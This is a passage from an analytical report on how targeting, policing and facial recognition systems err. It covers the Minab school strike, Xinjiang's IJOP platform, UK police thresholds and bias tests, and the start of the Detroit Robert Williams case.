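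The officer leading the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to lawmakers cited by Cohen. A US official told Cohen that it had been delayed since then for further examination because the failures went back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to expect no release before the elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still had not released the findings. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and gave details less than a month after it.

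The delay also affects how much the military can learn from the strike. In the third and last stage of a standard damage assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and they called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. The US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. But Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran could not use it to avoid similar errors.

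Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

A finding of human error would not settle whether the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and calls for accountability. Erfan writes that the United Nations considers the strike a likely war crime.

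### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence after Congress called for it in late 2022. Its work included updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, the center's former branch chief for civilian harm assessments, told AP that this work stopped when Hegseth cut the office. ProPublica reports that Bryant lost his job in the cuts, so he is not a neutral witness, but Bloomberg's sources describe the same reductions. By their account, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

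The error was about a decade old and predated the cuts. The office had existed for around two years without correcting it. Bryant says people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, so the school might have been missing from it even if the work had continued.

A full team would have provided another chance to catch the mistake, though a limited one. Ten people dividing up 1,000 targets, at two hours per target, would have needed 200 hours each, or four weeks at 50 hours a week. To help sooner, they would have had to start with the riskiest entries, such as old records of buildings at the edge of a base. Lawfare argues that the strike seems to be just the kind of mistake that the United States had previously been working to prevent. That fairly describes the programme's purpose, but it doesn't show that the programme would have saved this school.

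### A system can work as designed on a wrong label

Even if Maven did everything its designers intended, and every step after the building was labelled naval was accurate, the result would still have been an attack on a school. Maven would have read a record that described a naval building, attached the right coordinates and ranked the building against other targets. Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so a system that followed his priorities would have moved a supposed naval building up the list. The missile would then have hit the building that the planners had selected.

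Testing Maven for accuracy might not have exposed the outdated target record. Testers need ground truth, and the easiest substitute is the official database. If they scored answers against that database, nominating the school would count as correct, and a system that ignored the database and rejected the building because it had a playground would score lower.

Of the four problems from alignment research, robustness best explains how the label became wrong. The building was military when somebody classified it, and then its use changed. This is a form of distribution shift, although the usual examples involve new terrain or weather, and this one happened at a single address over several years. Calibration also matters because a label that reads only "military" looks as certain after ten years as after ten days.

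If 1% of listed buildings change use each year and every target on the list was last checked at the same time, the chance that a label is still right after *t* years is 0.99 to the power of *t*. Both assumptions are invented, but the model gives a rough idea of how quickly confidence in a label should fall.

| Years since last check | Share of labels now wrong | Wrong labels among 1,000 targets |
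|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 96 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 182 |

Most of these changes would not turn a military building into a school. Some would leave the building empty or give it a different military use. But the lower rows are plausible. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, The Decoder reports.

### Dates, rechecks and abstention

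The simplest safeguard would be to show the age of the evidence for each record next to the target. A "last reviewed" date would not be enough, because if staff reviewed the Minab entry several times without changing it, that date could have made a label from before 2015 look current. And if Cohen's sources are right that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence, even showing the age of the evidence might not have changed their decision.

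A forced recheck would be stronger. The software would block an old target from being put forward for a strike until an analyst had compared it with recent imagery and searched public sources. At two hours per target, 100 analysts working ten-hour days could recheck 1,000 targets in two days. This would be a real burden but probably a manageable one, because The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. A recheck would very likely have found the school, since the walls, the entrances and the sports field were all visible from above.

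In the usual procedure, as Albergotti describes it, people review the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images for changes. But a reviewer with outdated information has no anomaly to notice, so the software may never run. It would make more sense to run the comparison on every old entry first and have people examine any sites that had changed. This would produce many false alarms, since military bases get new walls too, but each would take only some of an analyst's time.

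A classifier is well suited to this job because it only has to detect that a building has changed in appearance since someone last decided whether it was a lawful target. It does not have to make that decision itself.

An abstention rule would go further. In machine learning, a model that can abstain gives no answer when its evidence is too weak. A similar rule for target records might change a label from "military" to "unconfirmed" when the evidence was more than two years old or two sources disagreed, and keep the building off ranked lists until somebody confirmed that it was military. If the analyst's tool had been linked to the target database in 2019, the note about the school would have triggered the rule seven years before the war.

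Delaying a strike to check the target could make commanders lose it when they most want it. This could be a serious problem for a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in an hour, but a much smaller one for a building. The New York Times found that American forces hit the Minab base again within about two hours, and the bombing continued for weeks. If the school had really been a naval building, American forces could have checked it and attacked it later.

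None of these rules would help much if commanders could switch them off as easily as they reportedly bypassed the database warnings. An override could require a named officer to give a written reason for each target. Doing this for 1,000 targets would be tedious enough to make checking a record less trouble than skipping the check. Militaries would have to request such a feature, and Lewis says they rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm.

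## Xinjiang's policing platform: flagging people for detention

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. It gathers data on residents and gives officials the names of people to investigate. Officials have sent many of those people to "political education" camps. According to credible estimates, the camps held up to a million people by 2019.

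The IJOP's records were often accurate, unlike the one that put the school in Minab on a target list. Many of the people the IJOP flagged had done what their records showed, such as taking a phone call from a sister abroad, and officials detained them for it.

The most detailed account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they could study the app's forms and source code but not the platform's central system.

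### What triggered a flag

The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries, and from forms that officials fill in when they visit people's homes. Some checkpoints have "data doors", which secretly record the identifying numbers of phones that pass through.

The platform uses these data to pick out behavior that departs from what the authorities consider normal. It flags people who use a phone or car registered to somebody else, leave their home district without permission, stay abroad "too long" or use an unusual amount of electricity. It also flags phones, cars and ID cards that it has lost track of.

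The app listed 36 "person types" for special attention. One was people who know welding and how to make explosives. Others were people who seldom use their front door, people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and people who have given up their smartphones. Another category covered the relatives of anyone who had opened a new phone account.

### What the officer recorded

For an alert about unusual electricity use, the officer received the meter reading and the dates. After investigating, the officer chose a reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no domestic purpose, and "no explanation". The officer then reported to the central system whether the police should look into the case further. Other forms required bank details, relatives' phone numbers and the person's account names on any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, such as WhatsApp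 and Skype.

The process was faster at checkpoints. When the platform matched a passer-by's ID card, phone or face to its lists, it could send officers instructions to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

The app also scored officials on how they completed these tasks. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) quotes an official who helped to run the system and who said that nobody could finish all the checks by doing them seriously. According to this official, the village committee and the police at first took people into custody if officials marked them as suspicious, but later the officials rarely marked anyone. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields, and wrote down that he had.

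### Fixed rules and learned models

Much of the platform seems to consist of simple if-then rules, although the authorities advertised it as sophisticated and predictive. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the driver should be investigated. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the central system also used learned models.

Later leaks describe equally basic scoring. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an AP investigation, draws on emails and software from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose product powered the IJOP. The software tagged people with labels such as "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned them, computed risk scores and decided whom to detain. The scores often used a 100-point scale, with deductions for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur.

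Some components, such as face recognition, were certainly learned from data. Researchers linked to the police and to the state company that built the IJOP had written about predicting a person's threat level from electricity use. It is not publicly known whether any such model went into service.

Training examples determined what SKYNET and Lavender looked for. In Xinjiang, officials wrote many of the criteria down, so Human Rights Watch could read them in the source code. Residents could not see the criteria, and a man whose phone the police had searched said that people did not know which apps or websites counted as unlawful.

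### The Aksu list

In late 2018 an anonymous source in Xinjiang gave Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees". It names more than 2,000 people from part of Aksu prefecture whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, with reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 close relatives. Its researchers also rang a foreign number in the entry for a woman they call Ms T, and her sister answered. The IJOP had flagged Ms T for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from that number in March 2017.

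Another entry is for a man who studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil. In 2013, one woman had visited Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once. One man had not paid rent on his land, and another person had lost an ID card that someone else then used. Officials described some detainees only as generally untrustworthy, or as young.

About 200 entries cite terrorism or extremism. Roughly 40 of the people in these entries had downloaded or shared banned material, and the other 160 were related to someone who had, or to someone in detention. None of the 200 entries contains an accusation of violence. The entries are only a sentence or two long, so officials may have known more than they wrote, but if they recorded details as minor as an overnight stay, they would probably have recorded a bomb plot too.

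### The government's account and later evidence

The Chinese government says it is preventing terrorism. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, leaked official documents about the camps and the IJOP. According to ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*, China's embassy in London called them "pure fabrication" and said Xinjiang had only vocational training centres. A specialist in classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the papers matched every official template he had seen. In 2025 the Xinjiang government told Kang that it respects legal rights and does not target any ethnic group.

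Xinjiang has suffered serious violence, including riots in 2009 that killed hundreds and a bombing at a railway station in 2014. A government white paper of March 2019 said the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. The leaked *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (Inkyfada, 2019) records that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Even if all 13,000 terrorists had been among them, nearly half of that week's flags would have been wrong, which undermines the claim that the platform is precise. The government could reply that the platform also looks for people who might become extremists, but that category is so loose that nobody could show a flag to be mistaken.

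The denial about ethnicity conflicts with the points deducted for being Uyghur. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reviews a study of more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The records include the phrase "Identification of Non-Han Persons" (the Han are China's majority ethnic group).

Other leaks suggest that the scale of detention was deliberate. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) analyses an internal speech from June 2018. The speech suggests that Xi knowingly supported the campaign and spending on more detention facilities, and it makes estimates of one to two million detainees more plausible.

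By 2020 officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and welfare, and to choose Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. The company that built the platform had supplied another IJOP to Yinchuan, in Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. The surveillance research group C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from 2024 and 2025 on Xinjiang data centres.

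### When detention counts as proof

Of the 24,412 people flagged in that week of 2017, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, together 67% of those flagged. Anyone who treated a detention as a confirmed suspicion could report that the platform was right 67% of the time, but that figure would describe only what officials did after a flag. If officials had detained everyone flagged, the figure would have been 100%, even if none of those people had planned anything.

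There is no public evidence that the platform's managers measured accuracy this way, but some of its categories made detention grounds for suspicion. One of the 36 person types was people who had been through political education. Another rule flagged relatives of people newly held for endangering security. In the table, the police start with 900 people chosen at random and detain two-thirds of everyone flagged, and each detention leads the platform to flag three relatives.

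| Round | Newly flagged | Detained | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 600 | 67% |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 67% |
| 3 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 67% |

After three rounds, the police have detained 4,200 people without evidence while recording steady success. The number detained each round keeps growing as long as the share of flagged people who are detained, multiplied by the number of relatives flagged per detainee, is greater than one. In practice, overlapping families would slow this growth. Officials could also slow it by clearing more people, but several told Kang and Human Rights Watch that they had arrest quotas to fill.

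The loop could be even shorter. When an ID card stopped appearing in the system, the platform assigned an official to find out why, and one of the answers the official could select was that the owner was in political education.

The clearances were unreliable too, because officials recorded, without checking, that villagers were in the fields. A model trained on these forms would learn to predict whom officials detained, which depended on quotas and fatigue as well as on anything the person had done.

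Later events would not correct the record either. If a detained man never attacks anyone, the police can credit his detention. To find out whether flags predict violence, they would have to leave some flagged people free and compare them with unflagged people. Suppose one unflagged person in 100,000 commits an attack each year, and flagged people are ten times as likely to do so. The police would have to leave 10,000 flagged people free for a year to expect one attack.

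People treated the flag itself as evidence. A former government engineer told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie". In 2018 the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a hospital pharmacist, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss told her she was a good person and shouldn't be listed. Then he looked her up, found her name and told her she would end up in the camps, and she did.

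### Whose intentions a system should match

Specification is harder when people want different things from a system, as the operators and the people they classified did in Xinjiang. The platform did fairly well at what its operators wanted. Official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal. Ms T's calls from abroad were what the authorities wanted to find. The authorities did recognise some outputs as errors, however. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people rated high-risk.

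Even the platform's fidelity depends on which operator's aims it is judged against. National leaders publicly promised precision, local offices had quotas to meet, and tired village officials wanted to finish their forms.

Whether the programme is legal is a separate question, and Human Rights Watch argues that it violates China's own laws. The constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve arrests, but neither seems to have taken part in these detentions. Using WhatsApp is not a crime in China, and no law limits how long a citizen may stay abroad. To comply with the law, the platform would have had to drop many of its rules. But a government can also change the law to suit the platform. Chinese rules on extremism already prohibit "abnormal" beards, so a system could flag men for such beards without breaking the law.

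Justice for the people classified depends on whether their conduct warrants what happens to them and whether they can learn of an accusation and answer it. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in police detention. A week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that the list changed every day and that he should avoid public places. He had no formal way to see or correct his record.

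Ms T's detention would not count as misalignment under the definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, because the authorities appear to have endorsed the reason for it. The definition usefully distinguishes a faulty tool from an abusive user, but an auditor who looked only for misalignment could approve this platform.

### Whether better accuracy would help

A more accurate face matcher would have helped some people. A former police officer in Xinjiang found, when he checked ID cards, that cameras often misidentified passers-by.

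A more accurate system would have been worse for others. Suppose that 5,000 people in a district have studied the Quran without permission. A poor system finds 2,000 of them and also flags 1,000 people who have not. If the police detain everyone flagged, a perfect system would raise the number of detainees from 3,000 to 5,000, none of whom had done anything to deserve detention. If a quota fixed the number at 3,000, perfect accuracy would change only who was detained.

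More careful review could also do harm. In Gaza, hasty checks reportedly failed to catch errors before a strike. In Xinjiang, however, an official may have kept a villager out of a camp by asking a leading question and closing the case. A more diligent official or an automated check would have removed that protection.

Improving a classifier's accuracy does more good when the category it detects is defensible. A system that looked only for people planning violence, with a court approving each arrest, would do less harm as its accuracy improved. But the engineer who spoke to Kang recalled that the authorities thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to miss one criminal. Operators with that preference would probably use a more accurate detector to catch more suspects, without reducing the number of innocent people detained.

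## Police facial recognition in Britain: who sets the threshold

British police also search crowds and databases for listed faces, but unlike the authorities in Xinjiang, they have let an outside laboratory measure how often the software is wrong. The published tests show that the threshold largely determines how many people the software wrongly picks out and how unevenly those errors are spread across ethnic groups. London's police appear to use a strict threshold for street cameras. Police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database in 2024 but reversed the decision a month later.

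### How a watchlist produces false alerts

Because live facial recognition compares each passing face with every photograph on the watchlist, the number of false alerts, as long as they are rare, is roughly:

false alerts = faces scanned × images on the watchlist × q

Here q is the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. Mansfield (2023) tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police (the Met, London's main force) and South Wales Police in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. His results imply that q is about 1 in 59 million at the software's default threshold of 0.60. If 30,000 shoppers pass a camera in a day and the watchlist has 10,000 images, the software makes 300 million comparisons and, at that rate, produces about five false alerts. Doubling the crowd or the watchlist doubles the number of false alerts,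 and lowering the threshold to 0.56 multiplies it by four to five.

### The 2023 test

Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies for actors and extras. In July and August 2022 the volunteers walked through the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The police watchlists did not include them. The laboratory later compared the saved video with its own list of 178,000 custody photographs, which had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. No force had used a watchlist a tenth as long, but a short one would have produced too few errors to measure.

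The volunteers made about 4,000 walks past the cameras. The laboratory replayed the walks with the volunteers' photographs on the list to measure how often the software recognised them, and without those photographs to measure false positives.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False positive rate, 178,000 images | Estimated rate, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 |
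| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | below 1 in 25,000 |

With adjusted face-detection settings and a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by.

This is much better evidence than the NSA's test on seven couriers, though the conditions favoured the software. The days were sunny, the volunteers' watchlist photographs were almost new, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. A wanted man with a five-year-old custody photograph and a reason to look away would be harder to recognise.

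Errors were uneven across ethnic groups at the lower thresholds. At 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White. White volunteers had made 45% of the walks and Black volunteers 29%. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and called the system "equitable".

That verdict is weaker than it sounds, because with so few errors only a very large imbalance would count as significant. At 0.60 with the adjusted settings, the software wrongly matched seven people, none of them White and all aged 21 to 30. If errors fell evenly across the four age bands, all seven would be in the same band only about one time in 4,000, so the age pattern at least is probably real. The software also recognised Black women in 83% of walks, compared with 90% for the other groups. A gap that large had a 5.1% probability of arising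 by chance, just over the laboratory's 5% cut-off, so a larger test might well have found a significant difference. The case for a threshold of 0.64 is simpler, because the software produced no false positives for anyone at that setting.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Between September 2024 and September 2025, live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in London, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and that the force counted ten false alerts. Officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people and did not stop the other four, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

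Figures for the calendar year 2025 are similar. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests. The Met's April 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, mentions 12 false alerts "last year".

At the 2023 test's rate of 1 in 6,000, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, not ten. A stricter threshold could explain the difference. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory now recommends a threshold of 0.64 for operations, and that the Home Office, the interior ministry, has adopted it. With a 10,000-image watchlist, the test result at 0.64 is consistent with between zero and about 125 false alerts in three million faces.

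A rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces measures the small risk that someone walking past the camera will be wrongly flagged. How far an officer should trust an alert depends on precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, 962 arrests imply at least about 1,900 alerts, and ten false ones would be about 0.5% of them. That is still a good result, but it is more than 1,500 times the rate per face.

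The share of alerts that are false rises quickly where few wanted people pass the cameras. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office news release, attributes 173 arrests to a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. About 470,000 people passed those cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At one false alert per 300,000 faces, the police would expect one or two false alerts in Croydon, against at least 173 useful ones. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) describes a £320,000 trial by the railway police that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The false alert rate per face was even lower than the Met's, but if there were only four correct alerts, one in five alerts would have been false.

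A correct alert is also not in itself a reason to arrest someone. The Home Office says police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The software may have identified all 86 correctly, but an accuracy test can't show whether the other 79 stops were worthwhile. That depends on whom the police put on the watchlist and why.

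### Who was wrongly flagged

Eight of the ten people in the Met's count of false alerts were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The second claim is hard to accept. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, the chance of eight or more among ten false alerts would be about 1%. That chance would exceed the usual 5% cut-off only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black.

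The software could produce this result even if it recognised Black faces as accurately as other faces. False matches usually pair people of the same ethnicity and sex, so a watchlist with many Black men will produce more false alerts for Black men in the crowd. The make-up of the list would then be partly at fault, but the same people would be stopped.

Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who campaigns against knife crime, in central London after facial recognition software matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. When he declined to give his fingerprints, officers threatened to arrest him, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

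A stricter threshold may not prevent this kind of mistake. The 2023 test included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, well above any threshold in the table. The software never confused them, but both were on the watchlist, so each twin's own photograph could score highest. If only one had been listed, the other would probably have set off an alert. Ordinary brothers look less alike, but an officer facing a close relative of a wanted man still needs other evidence, such as an identity document, and must be willing to accept it.

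### The Police National Database

Police across the United Kingdom can search about 19 million custody photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown person, often taken from CCTV. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The *Summary* accompanied the December 2025 release of a laboratory test of the database's algorithm, made by the company Cognitec.

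The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused the volunteers' photographs from 2022 and a reference set of about 180,000 images. The last four columns of the table give false positive rates per search. Cognitec's scores use a different scale from NEC's.

| Threshold | Correct matches found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
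| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false positives about 100 times as often as searches for White women, while the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. Comparing Black and White people as a whole would hide the difference between Black women and Black men.

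A false match can make a person whose custody photograph is in the database a suspect in someone else's crime. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the people in the submitted pictures had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the false top matches, although they were 7% of those arrested. The real figure would differ because the reference set had equal numbers from each group, unlike the national database.

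### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs knew about the bias for over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that the searches "returned results of limited benefit". The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change the following month.

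The Home Office and the council would not tell the journalists what the threshold was by December 2025, but the Home Office's own summary narrows it down. It says that at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. The laboratory measured rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large.

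Whether the police were right to object depends on what they lost when the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 keeps 92% of the correct matches. If police pictures were equally good, at most about 15% of searches could have found a correct match, and nearly three-quarters of the results at the lower threshold must have contained only wrong people. Losing those results would have saved officers' time. But CCTV pictures are often dark and blurred, and correct matches from bad pictures score lower, so the higher threshold may have hidden many real suspects.

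The police could find out by taking a few hundred searches that produced a candidate only at the lower threshold and checking how many led to a confirmed identification. Without such a check, the 56% measures only how often the software returned a name. Treating it as a measure of success repeats the mistake of counting targets in Gaza. Forces also had an obvious interest in getting more leads, while a wrong lead mainly harmed the person it named.

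In its defence, the Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review every potential match, and that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. These checks probably stop many errors. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. According to SC Media, campaigners have since cited a man's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match. The laboratory did not test the reviewers, so their ability to correct the algorithm's bias remains an assumption.

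The tests led the Home Office to buy a replacement, the Idemia algorithm described in the first section, which made no errors across a range of thresholds. Ministers expected it to enter service in 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office said forces could roll it out from 2027.

### What the courts have decided

The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned, brought the case. The court found that the force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force could not rely on the manufacturer's assurances and had not taken reasonable steps to check for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judgment still stands. The laboratory's test gave both forces the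 sort of evidence that South Wales Police had lacked.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's newer policy, dated September 2024. They lost in the High Court, whose *Press Summary* (2026) is dated 21 April 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, the judges rejected the argument that officers still had too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the technology, and held that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported the same day that an appeal was planned.

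Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the challenge was framed narrowly and left significant questions open. The court had to decide whether the policy was clear and predictable enough to be lawful, and a policy can meet that standard while still allowing an unwise threshold. The case also concerned live cameras in London, so the judgment doesn't settle whether police chiefs acted lawfully when they returned to a database setting they knew to be biased. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Met's system independently, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and would be unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

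### What police may still choose

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law specific to law enforcement's use of biometrics. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system, a legal code of practice would set common rules, and every system would need independent testing for bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the government "intends to introduce" the framework, and EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says it plans to do so through the Police Reform Bill. Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition is growing. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition by March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, and the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans.

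Until the law changes, forces have a good deal of freedom in setting the threshold. Biometric Update reports that they can go below the recommended 0.64, and quotes an April 2026 parliamentary briefing that says some live systems use 0.6. In the 2023 test, lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.6 raised the share of listed people recognised from 79% to 85%, but brought back false positives. A force might reasonably accept that trade-off to find a murderer, but would have a much weaker case for doing so to find shoplifters.

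Public testing at least lets outsiders argue about that choice. The laboratory has kept its volunteers' images, and by March 2026 it had used them to test a fourth company's software, Corsight's Apollo 4, so buyers can compare products on the same faces. But the findings on the database algorithm came out late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Winson writes in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the regulator later audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part.

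Compulsory bias testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the laboratory had already tested the algorithm and the police already had the results. A test's result also depends on the threshold and on which errors it counts. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's algorithm produced no false positives for any group, but it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. At 0.80, it found the right person in about 99% of searches for every group, but false positives were very uneven between groups. A pass would be meaningful only if it covered both kinds of error at a particular threshold, and if a force that wanted a lower threshold had to publish it and get approval from someone who does not need the leads.

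## Facial recognition in US arrests and immigration checks

American police also search large photo databases to identify an unknown face, and some have arrested the wrong person as a result. In the best-documented case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. Sworn testimony and expert reports from his lawsuit reconstruct the search in detail. Immigration officers now run similar searches on the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

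### Why a search can always find somebody

*Expert Witness Report* (King, 2023), by a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers hired, explains how such a search works. The software finds the face in the probe image and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with the stored template of every photograph in the database, gives each pair a similarity score and lists the photographs with the highest scores.

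The Michigan State Police system that flagged Williams returned either 243 candidates or none, apparently with no minimum score. If the person sought is not in the database, every candidate on such a list is wrong. Even if he is, and each person appears only once, at least 242 of the 243 candidates are wrong.

A high rank shows only that a photograph resembles the probe image more than the rest of the database does. The chance that the top candidate is the right person depends on two other numbers:

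chance that the top candidate is right = chance that the person is in the database × chance that the search ranks that person first if so

The second number can be very high. *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (King, 2023) quotes a US government finding that the best algorithms fail to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. But that figure assumes good portraits and a person who is in the database. If a thief has a 50% chance of being in the database, and the image is so poor that the search would rank him first only one time in ten even if he were, the top candidate has a 5% chance of being the thief, though the ranked list looks the same as it would for a good portrait of someone in the database.

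In a very large database, even a photograph with a high similarity score can show the wrong person. If one in a million comparisons between different people produced a convincing false match, a search of Michigan's 49 million photographs would return about 49 of them.

### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police obtained stills from the shop's video, and an analyst at the Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on one of them on 8 March 2019. King estimates that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Software vendors had told him that the risk of a false match rises significantly below 35 pixels. Shadows and the cap also hid much of the face.

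The analyst ran the image through three systems:

| System | Candidates returned | Where Williams appeared |
|---|---|---|
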